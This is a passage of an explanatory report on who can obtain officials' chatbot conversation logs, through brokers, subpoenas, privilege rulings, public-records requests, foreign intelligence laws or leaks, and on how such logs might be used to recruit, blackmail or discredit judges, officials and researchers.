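The 2024 Act and California's Delete Act have a gap that matters more for chats than for addresses. They apply to brokers, roughly defined as companies that sell data about people they did not collect it from or have no direct relationship with. Character.AI collected its chats from its own users, so neither law obviously covers its auction. The publisher of a browser extension could make the same argument, but a company that bought the chats from the publisher and resold them could not. The Justice Department's rule instead depends on whether the buyer collected the data, so it could apply to a sale of Character.AI's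 logs to a Chinese company.

California's system is the only one of the five that lets ordinary people act on data a broker already holds. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers had to start acting on the requests in August. Brokers find a person's records by comparing details such as the name, email address and phone number. A broker that stores prompts under random IDs may find no match and keep the prompts, even if one of them contains the person's name. A judge's deletion request could therefore miss prompts that a buyer could still trace to her.

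eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* describes a revised bill, backed by Senator Elizabeth Warren, that would ban companies from buying or selling Americans' health and location data, including data collected through AI services. The ban would cover the judge's questions about sleeping pills but not her doubts about an expert witness.

### Has anyone used purchased chats against an official?

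There is no publicly known case of someone using commercially collected AI chats to identify a person and force them out of a job. Koi and Dryburgh showed that companies collect chats in bulk and that customers can read some of them. The Burrill case showed that a buyer can identify one man in records that contain no names and force him out of his job.

An adversary who wants a particular judge's chats can buy them only if she installed an extension or used a service that sells chat logs. If one chatbot user in 100 were in such a database, which is a guess, the adversary would have a 99% chance of finding nothing on her. An adversary interested in any of the 1,738 active federal judges could expect to find about 17 if they all used chatbots, and fewer in practice. Buying chats is therefore more useful to someone looking for anyone useful, as an intelligence service often is, than to a litigant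 concerned with one judge.

The lack of a known case is stronger evidence against some harms than others. A newspaper that exposed a judge's private questions would have to explain where it got them, as The Pillar did, and so far none has. Blackmail could have gone unreported, because the blackmailer would have explained the source only to the judge.

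## When can courts, police, the public or foreign states obtain the logs?

The law entitles some people to demand the judge's chats, so they may not have to steal or buy them. Police can take a warrant to the provider, a former husband can request the chats in a custody case, and an intelligence agency can order a company to hand them over and keep the order secret. How well the law protects a message depends on who requests it, and often on whether it concerns her work or her private life.

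### Warrants and subpoenas

American law protects what a person wrote more strongly than the account details around it. A prosecutor can usually obtain a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, without a judge's approval. A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, meaning a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI (2026) asks American authorities for at least a subpoena before releasing metadata such as a name or payment record, and for a warrant or its equivalent before releasing prompts, answers or files.

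OpenAI says it notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency. Investigators still preparing a warrant can ask the company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, then for another 90. If the judge deleted the custody conversation the day after such a request, OpenAI could still have a copy five months later.

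OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of these requests. OpenAI's latest figures are on its *Trust & transparency* page. The newest report that Anthropic (2026) listed in July covers the second half of 2025.

| Provider and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
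| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content grew elevenfold in a year and a half, from a very low base. In the second half of 2025, the company released content from 84 accounts in response to 62 of the 75 requests. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so police obtained the chats of roughly one user in ten million. But investigators do not pick accounts at random, and a judge whom prosecutors suspected of taking bribes would face a much higher risk.

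Investigators do not always need to know a user's name. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to identify an unknown user from their prompts. Using an invented name therefore gives an official little protection from the police, although it may help against someone who steals the logs.

For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's Irish company requires an order that a judge has authorised under Irish law. Police in other countries normally have to go through their governments, for example under a treaty on mutual legal assistance. But OpenAI's American and Irish companies both say they may answer a foreign order directly "in some cases", if it would bind a local company and is consistent with human rights norms. If a government is putting pressure on its courts, the safety of a judge's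 logs would depend partly on how OpenAI's staff applied that test.

Sometimes a provider contacts the police without being asked. OpenAI scans chats for signs of danger, and its reviewers report a user if they see an imminent and credible threat to other people. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT for weeks that he planned to murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, local police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts, and he pleaded guilty in August. A judge who asked a chatbot to summarize a defendant's threats would be relying on a reviewer to notice that the threats weren't hers, though a reviewer presumably would.

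Police often need none of this, because people hand over their phones. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that chats usually reach criminal cases through phone searches, and that most people consent to them. In Missouri, a student suspected of damaging 17 cars in a university car park let police look through his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him.

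### Lawsuits

Waldvogel and De Vynck reviewed public records and local news for The Washington Post and found 12 American court cases in two years, criminal and civil combined, that cited chatbot logs. This is a minimum, since police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect.

In civil cases, the parties usually obtain the logs through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant material from the other. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, arguing that their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put them on the public record. In one, he asked the chatbot what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His side later settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against Meta. One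 of his lawyers said the logs did not affect either outcome.

A Michigan tyre salesman was sued by his former employer for taking its customers to a rival. His lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The search revealed that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, even under a court order. The employer argued that he had tampered with evidence. In August 2026 the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal costs because she found compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information.

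Litigants usually get the chats from the other party rather than the provider. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas only through California courts, or through Irish procedures for European users, and may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the opponent. It also warns that a name or phone number alone may not be enough to find the account. These obstacles do not protect users' chats when the provider is the defendant, as the New York Times case showed.

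The imaginary judge's former husband is the litigant most likely to seek her logs. Her messages about sleeping pills bear directly on who should look after the children, so his lawyer could ask for them, and she would have to hand them over or explain to the court why she shouldn't. Her doubts about the expert witness are safer because American courts have long refused to let litigants question judges about how they reached a decision, though it is unclear how far that protection covers a commercial chatbot's records.

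### Why a chatbot does not count as a lawyer

Attorney–client privilege usually lets a client refuse to reveal communications with her lawyer if they were kept confidential and their purpose was legal advice. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026) on whether the privilege covers chats with a public AI service, in what appears to be the first American ruling on the question.

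Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew he was the target of a fraud investigation when he asked Claude to help him work out his defence. This produced about 31 documents, which he later shared with his lawyers. The FBI found them when it searched his home under a warrant, so prosecutors did not need Anthropic's help.

Rakoff ruled that the documents failed at least two of the three tests for privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which alone was enough to defeat the claim. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected prompts and answers, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought the third test was a closer call, but Heppner had not used Claude at his lawyers' request. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but unprivileged documents do not become privileged that way. Rakoff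 also held that Heppner had lost privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he typed into Claude.

Heppner also invoked the work product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a legal dispute and can apply where attorney–client privilege does not. Rakoff limited the doctrine to material that lawyers or their agents prepare, but said Claude might arguably have counted as an agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Heppner was convicted of securities fraud and wire fraud in May.

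Two other federal courts have protected AI materials, both in employment discrimination suits brought by people without a lawyer (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026, *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*). In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court treated a woman's ChatGPT materials as work product and refused to make her hand them over. A person loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and the court held that AI programs are "tools, not persons". In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court agreed, but made the man say which AI tool he had used so that the company could check whether its confidential information was safe there.

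These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they seem to. People who represent themselves do the lawyer's job, and the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party or by a lawyer. Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges, and the appeals court above Rakoff applies a narrower rule in criminal cases. An official under investigation who has hired a lawyer is in Heppner's position.

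The main dispute is over whether typing something into a chatbot counts as disclosing it to someone else. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that sells AI to courts, argue that it does not. In their view, Claude is software like an online word processor and cannot testify or choose to pass on what users type. They add that lawyers do not lose privilege by keeping their files with Microsoft or Google, whose terms also allow some access. Langan and colleagues accept that the risk may be tiny, but reply that the comparison fails when a provider trains on chats, because researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages of their training data.

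McCormack and Klapper have the stronger argument about confidentiality, since courts have tolerated similar terms from email and storage companies for years. If the court had accepted it, the passages in which Heppner repeated his lawyers' advice might have stayed privileged, but Claude's own suggestions would still not have been a lawyer's advice.

Commentators also disagree about managed accounts. The National Law Review (2026) reads the ruling as resting on two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction, so that changing either could change the result. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also applies to business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Even if a ministry gets a better contract with its AI provider, its staff's legal questions may not be privileged.

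### Should there be an "AI privilege"?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the law to treat AI chats more like conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he points out that society already decided to protect those conversations, and says the company is lobbying for the same protection for AI chats. A privilege would serve users, and it could also have spared OpenAI some of the fight over its logs in the copyright cases.

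The best argument for an AI privilege is that people would speak more candidly and could seek help that shame or cost keeps them from seeking elsewhere. *Against an AI Privilege* (Robbins, 2025) rejects this argument, calling such a privilege premature under current conditions. Rakoff drew on the essay for the point that existing privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", for example with a licensed professional who can face discipline for betraying a confidence. On that reasoning, the judge could keep what she told a psychotherapist about her anxiety out of most federal cases, but not the same words typed into ChatGPT.

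Legislators have not taken up Altman's idea so far. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts American bills under headings such as age checks, disclosures, advertising and limits on sharing data, but has no heading for a court privilege. Even if a privilege passed, it would only keep chats out of legal proceedings and would not stop thieves or brokers from obtaining them.

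### When an official's prompts are public records

Public records laws let anyone ask a government body for documents about its work, and journalists have begun to request chatbot logs. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, explains that courts would ask whether the log is a public record and, if so, whether the government has shown that one of the law's exemptions covers it. As of September 2026, no American court had published a decision applying these tests to officials' conversations with a chatbot, so each agency was deciding for itself.

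Some public bodies have released AI chat logs. In 2025 two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, used Washington State's records law to obtain ChatGPT logs from two cities, where staff had used it for mayoral letters, grant applications, policy documents and replies to residents. The logs exposed alleged bid-rigging. They also showed that half of a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham asked state authorities for money for a Native American tribe was copied word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas Department of Transportation has also released AI chat logs.

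Other public bodies have refused to release chat records. The US housing department and the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, refused requests for the prompts behind some of their policies. The city of Colorado Springs refused to give a television station its mayor's chats. The housing department and Colorado Springs relied on the deliberative process exemption, which protects advice and drafts that come before a decision so that officials can argue frankly and change their minds.

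The Washington logs are a good argument for disclosure. Residents learned who had really written a request for public money, and they learned of an alleged crime that the finished documents presumably would not have shown. A city cannot release the training data and algorithms behind the answers because it does not have them, though Zansberg argues that the public should see those too.

The exemption is easier to justify for chat logs than for most documents, because officials type half-formed ideas into a chatbot that they would leave out of a memo. Published logs are also available to foreign governments and anyone else who wants to know how a mayor thinks. But most work secrets lose their value quickly, so agencies could release many logs late, with personal details removed, with little harm to either interest.

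Disclosure could also drive officials to their personal accounts, where many already do some of their work. But Washington's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that work messages on a public employee's private phone can be public records, and the same reasoning seems to apply to work prompts in a private ChatGPT account. An official who uses one account for both might have to search three years of chats, including health questions, to separate the work chats from the personal ones.

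Judges, officials and researchers are not equally exposed to public records requests. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not federal courts, so a journalist could not use it to get a federal judge's chats. State public records laws cover mayors and usually the staff of public universities. The chats of a researcher at an American state university may therefore be easier to obtain than those of a federal judge.

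The most senior official in these cases is President Trump. In October 2026 two Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to him about reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025, during a meeting with Elon Musk. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro the following month. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Raskin and Garcia argued that his questions and Grok's answers belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. They asked for a closed-door briefing on how the White House keeps such records and who can access the data.

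If the reports are right, the conversation supports arguments for both disclosure and secrecy. Voters have an interest in knowing whether a chatbot influenced a decision to use force. But in December 2025 the conversation would have been among the most valuable intelligence in any chat log, and Musk's company may have had a copy. The 1978 Act deals with this by normally barring the public from requesting a president's records until five years after he leaves office.

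Less prominent officials have vaguer rules. The National Archives tells federal agencies to keep a record of AI use if they rely on it to make decisions or conduct official business. As Wilkinson notes, each agency decides when a chat has gone beyond personal convenience. If nobody classes a log as a record, it can stay on the provider's computers while the agency keeps no copy.

### What foreign states can demand

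Foreign governments can request logs through the police channels above, but intelligence law also lets some obtain them less publicly. Which government matters depends mainly on where the provider is.

The Chinese government can demand chat logs from DeepSeek, which stores its users' data in China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. These bodies must follow approval procedures, but DeepSeek could hardly challenge a request before an independent court, and a foreign user would probably never hear of one.

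Some Western legal scholars think people overstate the reach of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, since it sets out a general duty and refers to cooperation "in accordance with law". The Chinese government says it has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. Neither point is much reassurance to a foreign official, because a request for their chat logs could be legal in China.

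There is little evidence that Chinese agencies have used these powers on chatbot logs. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no proof. Governments that have banned DeepSeek from official devices have mostly done so because of what Chinese law allows those agencies to do.

Everyone outside the United States has a similar problem with Washington, and more of them use American chatbots than Chinese ones. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government obtain the content of chats as well as account details. Section 702 of the Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, covers foreigners whom the government believes to be abroad. It works in three steps:

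1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want.
2. A special court reviews the certification and the rules for handling the data, usually once a year.
3. Intelligence analysts choose the individual targets, and the government directs the provider to hand over their communications.

Judges do not approve individual targets, and a target need not be suspected of wrongdoing. Foreign intelligence includes information that relates to the conduct of American foreign policy, so a French minister's draft position on tariffs could qualify. Storing the data in Europe may not protect it, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored, in response to a valid warrant or order. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not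 guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

Europe's worry about American access to its data is better founded in one respect than the worry about DeepSeek, because the American government is known to use its surveillance powers on a large scale. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from Microsoft, Google, Apple and others under Section 702, and the government reported about 269,000 targets for 2023. The EU's highest court struck down a major agreement on data transfers to the United States in 2020, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

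Chatbots seem to have been a small part of this, at least at OpenAI. American companies may report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic publishes its figures a year late and most recently reported between 0 and 99, for 2024. Because the ranges include zero, outsiders can't tell whether an agency has ever obtained a chat this way. At most 249 OpenAI accounts were affected in that period, a tiny share of ChatGPT's foreign users but enough to cover the cabinets of about ten countries.

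## Could chat logs be used to recruit, coerce or discredit an official?

No spy service or criminal is publicly known to have used stolen chatbot conversations to recruit, blackmail or disgrace a judge, an official or a researcher. The nearest examples involve chats that journalists obtained lawfully. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to get the work-related ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The story did him little visible harm, and he kept his job.

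Other private records about officials have escaped before, and what happened to them is the best available guide to what might happen to chats.

| Records | Whose | What the takers did with them | How close to a chat log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance files, 2015 | 21.5 million people | Nothing publicly confirmed | Similar private subjects, but sworn answers to set questions |
| Ashley Madison accounts, 2015 | About 36 million accounts | Published them; other criminals then blackmailed users | A secret tied to an account, with little text |
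| Vastaamo therapy notes, 2020 | About 33,000 patients | Blackmailed the company, then the patients | Closest in content, though therapists wrote them |
| Kash Patel's personal email, 2026 | The FBI's director | Published photographs and emails | Years of everyday text, but written for other people |
| Yonatan Urich's WhatsApp messages, 2026 | An adviser to Israel's prime minister | Published them before an election | Drafts and unguarded advice, but another person holds a copy |

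### The clearance files

To get a security clearance, an American official fills out a form of more than 100 pages about debts, drug use, arrests, psychiatric treatment, relatives and foreign contacts. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had copied these forms, along with notes from investigators' interviews and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China, whose government said the hackers were criminals and that it had arrested them.

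In the eleven years since this theft, no public case has shown China using a file to threaten the person it describes, which suggests that private facts alone are not enough to set off a wave of blackmail. The best-known consequence was that the CIA withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, according to The Washington Post. The stolen files covered State Department staff but not the CIA's, so anyone who compared them with a list of embassy personnel could look for missing names that might belong to CIA officers.

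Blackmail may really have been rare, since an official who reports it exposes the spy service's operation. Successful cases may also still be secret. The embassy example suggests that a service could also compare chats with each other and with outside records. If it had the logs of forty people in a trade ministry, it could notice that six of them had started asking about steel in the same week, without needing details of their private lives.

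The clearance files were more reliable than chats, because applicants can go to prison for lying on the form. But the stolen files contained nothing added after the day of the theft, whereas a thief with access to a chat account can keep collecting new chats for as long as that access lasts.

### Criminals who wrote to everyone

Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, kept its therapists' notes in a badly protected database. In October 2020 a hacker demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from the company and began publishing patients' notes when it did not pay. He also put the whole database online for a few hours, apparently by mistake. Then he emailed the patients and asked each for €200 within a day, or €500 if they were late.

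In 2024 a Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of more than 20,000 attempts at aggravated extortion and 20 completed ones. On those figures about one patient in 1,000 paid, though this excludes anyone who paid without reporting it.

If the imaginary judge had told a therapist what she told ChatGPT about the sleeping pills and the custody dispute, the therapist would have written a summary, but the log has her own words. The Finnish payment rate is a poor guide to how she would respond to blackmail, because Kivimäki was writing to thousands of strangers about notes that other people might already have downloaded. A blackmailer with a case before the judge would target her specifically, demand a ruling instead of €200, and threaten to reveal something that nobody else had seen.

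Hackers published customer data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Other criminals downloaded it and emailed users, asking for a few hundred dollars to keep quiet. The security company Vade Secure reported a new round of these emails in early 2020, more than four years after the leak. Some customers had paid $19 to erase their profiles, and the US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had kept some of their information anyway.

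The site had never checked its users' email addresses, and the leak included one in Tony Blair's name. A Scottish member of parliament whose old address appeared in the data denied any contact with the company. A chat log usually contains more evidence of who wrote it than an email address does, but chats could still be attributed to the wrong person if a family shares a computer that stays logged in to one person's account.

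A blackmailer may not need an official's chat logs to threaten to release them. ThaiCERT's *Data Leaked by ShinyHunters Used in Sextortion Email Scam* (2026) describes emails that demanded payment within 48 hours and claimed access to the recipient's camera, keyboard and browsing history. Some recipients' addresses had appeared in leaked data, but there was no evidence that the senders had accessed anyone's device. A similar bluff about a judge's chats would be hard for her to dismiss, because most heavy users have typed something they would rather keep private.

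### Leaks that aim to embarrass

In March 2026 the pro-Iranian group Handala published material from the personal email account of Kash Patel, the director of the FBI. Reuters' *Iran-Linked Hackers Breach FBI Director’s Personal Email, Publish Photos and Documents* (2026) describes photographs of him smoking cigars and posing with a large bottle of rum. The emails covered travel plans, letting agents, family and colleagues, according to Bloomberg Government's *Patel Photos, Emails Among Details Leaked by Pro-Iran Group* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many of the records were more than ten years old.

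Handala presented the leak as a reply to the FBI's seizure of its web domains. Gil Messing of the security company Check Point, quoted by Malay Mail (2026), said that Iran wanted to embarrass US officials and "make them feel vulnerable". A judge's old questions to a chatbot about insomnia could serve that purpose, as could old holiday bookings.

The leak of Yonatan Urich's messages did more political damage. Urich is a close adviser to Benjamin Netanyahu, and his WhatsApp conversations appeared online on 11 October 2026, 16 days before Israel's parliamentary election. His representatives confirmed the hack and threatened to sue over publication, according to Antipov's Russian-language report *Хак года на коленке* (2026). Urich had reportedly used AI to build a news-tracking tool and published its code with a security flaw, but nobody has shown that the hackers used it to get in.

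In the messages, Amit Segal, the chief political analyst of Israel's Channel 12, discussed campaign videos with Urich and suggested which of Netanyahu's actions to stress. Urich also sent him the text of a speech before Netanyahu gave it. Much of the embarrassment therefore fell on Segal, who had to explain on air how he balances journalism with his contacts in politics.

People now use chatbots for the same work. An adviser who asked ChatGPT which theme would appeal most to voters would leave a similar record, though no journalist would be involved. The record would probably make a weaker story, since asking a chatbot for campaign advice breaks no professional rule. It could still do harm if the adviser had typed what the campaign privately thought of its voters.

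### How spies approach officials and researchers now

Spies already recruit people without chat logs, often by offering money. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) reports that Taiwan accuses Chinese operatives of searching social media for soldiers in debt, offering them loans, and then pressing them for secrets and introductions to colleagues. In Germany, prosecutors allege that a married couple posed as interpreters and car-industry employees to get to know professors of AI, computer science and aerospace. Some of the professors went to China to give paid lectures, supposedly on civilian subjects, to audiences from state arms companies.

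OpenAI's February 2026 report shows the opening move of such an approach in unusual detail, because the people behind it drafted their emails in ChatGPT. They were the users in mainland China who posed as a Hong Kong consultancy, which they called Nimbus Hub. They wanted each email to an American state official or policy analyst to do five things:

1. Present the firm as an expert in geopolitics, with a link to its website.
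2. Flatter the recipient by citing their career in public service as proof that they suited the role.
3. Offer well-paid online work, with bonuses, while staying vague about what the work was.
4. Reassure the recipient that the work was relaxed and confidential and that payment would be prompt.
5. Move the conversation quickly to a video call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams.

One of the accounts also asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails, and found no evidence that any target replied.

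State officials are a sensible target. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that many states are not well equipped to track and respond to Chinese spying, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

Much of that hearing was about researchers in private companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", the firms that build the most advanced AI. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American efforts to stop foreign spies had fallen far behind.

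In his written testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith names three threats to these companies: hacking, disloyal staff, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. His example of a disloyal employee is Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. Ding had taken over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material on AI and was quietly setting up his own company in China.

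Researchers' own chat logs could help a spy, though Feith does not list them as a threat. A researcher who uses a chatbot at home may paste in code, or complain about a manager in a way that would interest a spy looking for recruits.

### What a chat history would add

The people who drafted the Nimbus Hub emails had little personal information to work with. For one American living in Shanghai, they gave ChatGPT screenshots of the person's LinkedIn profile. Intelligence officers often group the reasons people agree to spy as money, ideology, coercion and ego, or MICE. A LinkedIn profile mostly helps a recruiter appeal to ego. A chat history might help with all four, since people ask chatbots about overdrafts, lost faith in their government, secrets and colleagues who took the credit.

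A policy analyst might tell a chatbot that his contract ends in June, that he owes €20,000, and that his director presents his work as her own. A recruiter who read this could write to him in May, offer a fee that would roughly cover the debt, and praise a paper his director took credit for. The log might also show that he had once asked how to report a suspicious job offer, in which case the recruiter would do better to approach someone else.

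Experiments have measured part of this advantage, with mixed results. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated online against either a person or the model. When GPT-4 was given facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, its advantage over human debaters was too small to rule out chance.

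*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), a study about 85 times as large, found a much smaller effect. It tested AI models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, and personalising the arguments increased the average shift in opinion by less than half a percentage point. The larger study is the better guide to the effect of personalisation in political argument.

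Personal details seem to help more with phishing, which means tricking people into clicking a link or giving up a password. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got a message that an AI system had written after researching them online, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% of those who got ordinary spam. Some of that gap is probably due to better writing rather than the personal details.

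These experiments did not use facts like the analyst's debt. They also assigned the persuader a target and measured the effect of the message, whereas a recruiter can choose whom to write to and when. The Taiwanese accusations suggest that this choice matters more than how well the message is written, because a loan tempts only someone who needs money.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic would say that email and phone data are richer than chats and that adversaries already target them. A former official told Defense One (2026) that Iranian hackers often target the personal email accounts of people in the US administration. In October 2026 hackers leaked the details of 41,000 employees of the Department of Homeland Security, according to TechSpot's *Hackers leak details of 41,000 Homeland Security employees* (2026). A foreign intelligence service with that list and access to a few inboxes could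 do a great deal to recruit, coerce or discredit officials without reading their chats.

Criminals steal chatbot logins, but too few for any one official to be a likely victim. IT Brew (2026) reports IBM's finding that password-stealing software had collected about 300,000 ChatGPT logins when the service had about 800 million weekly users. That is about one login for every 2,700 users. If all 1,738 active US federal judges had ChatGPT accounts and faced the same risk as other users, the expected number of stolen logins among them would be less than one.

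Few spies would attack an official for the chats alone. But a thief who controls a personal inbox can often get into the chatbot account too, and a Google login opens both Gmail and Gemini, so taking the chats may require little extra effort. Some attackers do want chats specifically. Microsoft investigated malicious browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and copied users' chats. They had about 900,000 installations and appeared in more than 20,000 organisations.

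A log's length offers little protection, because AI can pick out the parts useful for extortion. Gizmodo describes a criminal who had Claude sort stolen data by its value for that purpose. Anthropic caught the criminal, but a state could run its own model with no outside company watching. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that the Chinese law enforcement user whose status reports OpenAI read had described using locally run Chinese models for other work.

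Ambiguity is a better objection. The judge may have asked about sleeping pills for her mother, for a novel or for a case, and how far that protects her depends on what the adversary wants:

- **To recruit.** An adversary who misreads a log wastes an approach and may alert the target. The analyst with the debts might turn out to be studying household debt.
- **To coerce.** The judge knows what she meant, so she has less to fear from a threat based on a misunderstanding, unless she doubts that anyone would believe her.
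- **To discredit.** Ambiguity helps her least here, because people who read one message in a headline never see the other 5,999.

An official could also deny that the chats are hers, since anyone can type a transcript. Email is harder to disown because many mail systems add a cryptographic signature. In 2016, outsiders used these signatures to confirm some of the emails that hackers had taken from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. A WhatsApp message is also harder to deny because the recipient has a copy. With a chatbot, only the provider could confirm the conversation, and it would have good reasons to say nothing.

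Officials already commonly deny leaks of material richer than chat logs. When Handala published what it said were the contents of a phone belonging to Netanyahu's chief of staff, Tzachi Braverman, his office said it had identified no breach, according to Israel Hayom (2025).

A judge could deny that stolen chats are real, but evidence may contradict the denial. A thief who still controls the account could show it to a reporter, and details in the chats might match the judge's hearings or travel. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz said it had checked that Urich's messages were authentic, and a newspaper could try to do the same with chats.

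Because chats are easy to fake, an enemy could also discredit the judge with invented ones, without stealing anything. A few fake messages among hundreds of real ones would be especially hard to refute, since she would have to admit that the rest were real. Emmanuel Macron's campaign said that hackers had mixed fake documents with real ones when they published its emails two days before France's presidential vote in 2017.

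### Officials who stop asking

Fear of a leak can do harm even if no leak happens, because people change what they look up when they think someone may be watching. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by a fifth or more after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. In a 2013 survey of writers by PEN America, 16% of respondents said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Neither study concerned chatbots, but officials have more to lose than most Wikipedia readers.

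A judge who fears that her chat logs could be used against her might stop asking a chatbot for the best argument against her own draft ruling. That question is one of the most useful she could ask, and one of the easiest to misrepresent. If she stops asking it, the ruling may go out with a weakness the chatbot would have found, which would harm the people in the case. A researcher who studies extremist groups might avoid chatbots for fear of how the questions would look, and take weeks longer over work that a government is waiting for.

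Worried officials may also switch to something less safe. The judge could ask a clerk to put the question to a chatbot from the clerk's own account, or could choose a specialist legal tool that seems more discreet. But several specialist tools sent more data to advertising companies than ChatGPT did.

The effect could be worse for health. In 2016 the US government narrowed the question about mental health treatment on its security clearance form, partly because it feared that people were avoiding treatment so they wouldn't have to report it. An official who won't tell a doctor or a chatbot about a drinking problem may tell nobody. The problem then goes untreated and stays secret, which gives a blackmailer more leverage than a problem the official has dealt with.

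The number of officials who hold back for this reason is unknown. Nearly 40% of the federal judges in the American survey had used no AI tool in their judicial work, but some may have avoided them for other reasons, such as ChatGPT's history of inventing citations.

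## What do governments tell officials about using chatbots?

Britain, the United States and Australia give their staff similar instructions not to type anything confidential into public chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the imaginary judge followed them, her log would contain no draft rulings or witnesses' names, but it would still contain the sleeping pills and the custody dispute, because those are private matters she types about at home.

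The table compares the main rules and advice. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Rules or advice | Who is covered | Personal accounts and home use | Main concern | Extensions and deletion | After a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, England and Wales (October 2025) | Judges, clerks, support staff | Work devices advised; no rules for private chats | Confidentiality | Turn off chat history; extensions not mentioned | Tell a senior judge and the Judicial Office; report personal data as a data incident |
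| US federal courts (July 2025) | Judges and all court staff | — | Confidentiality | — | — |
| New York State courts (October 2025) | Judges and all court staff | Court work on any device | Confidentiality | No AI software on court devices unless the courts provide it; deletion not mentioned | Not mentioned |
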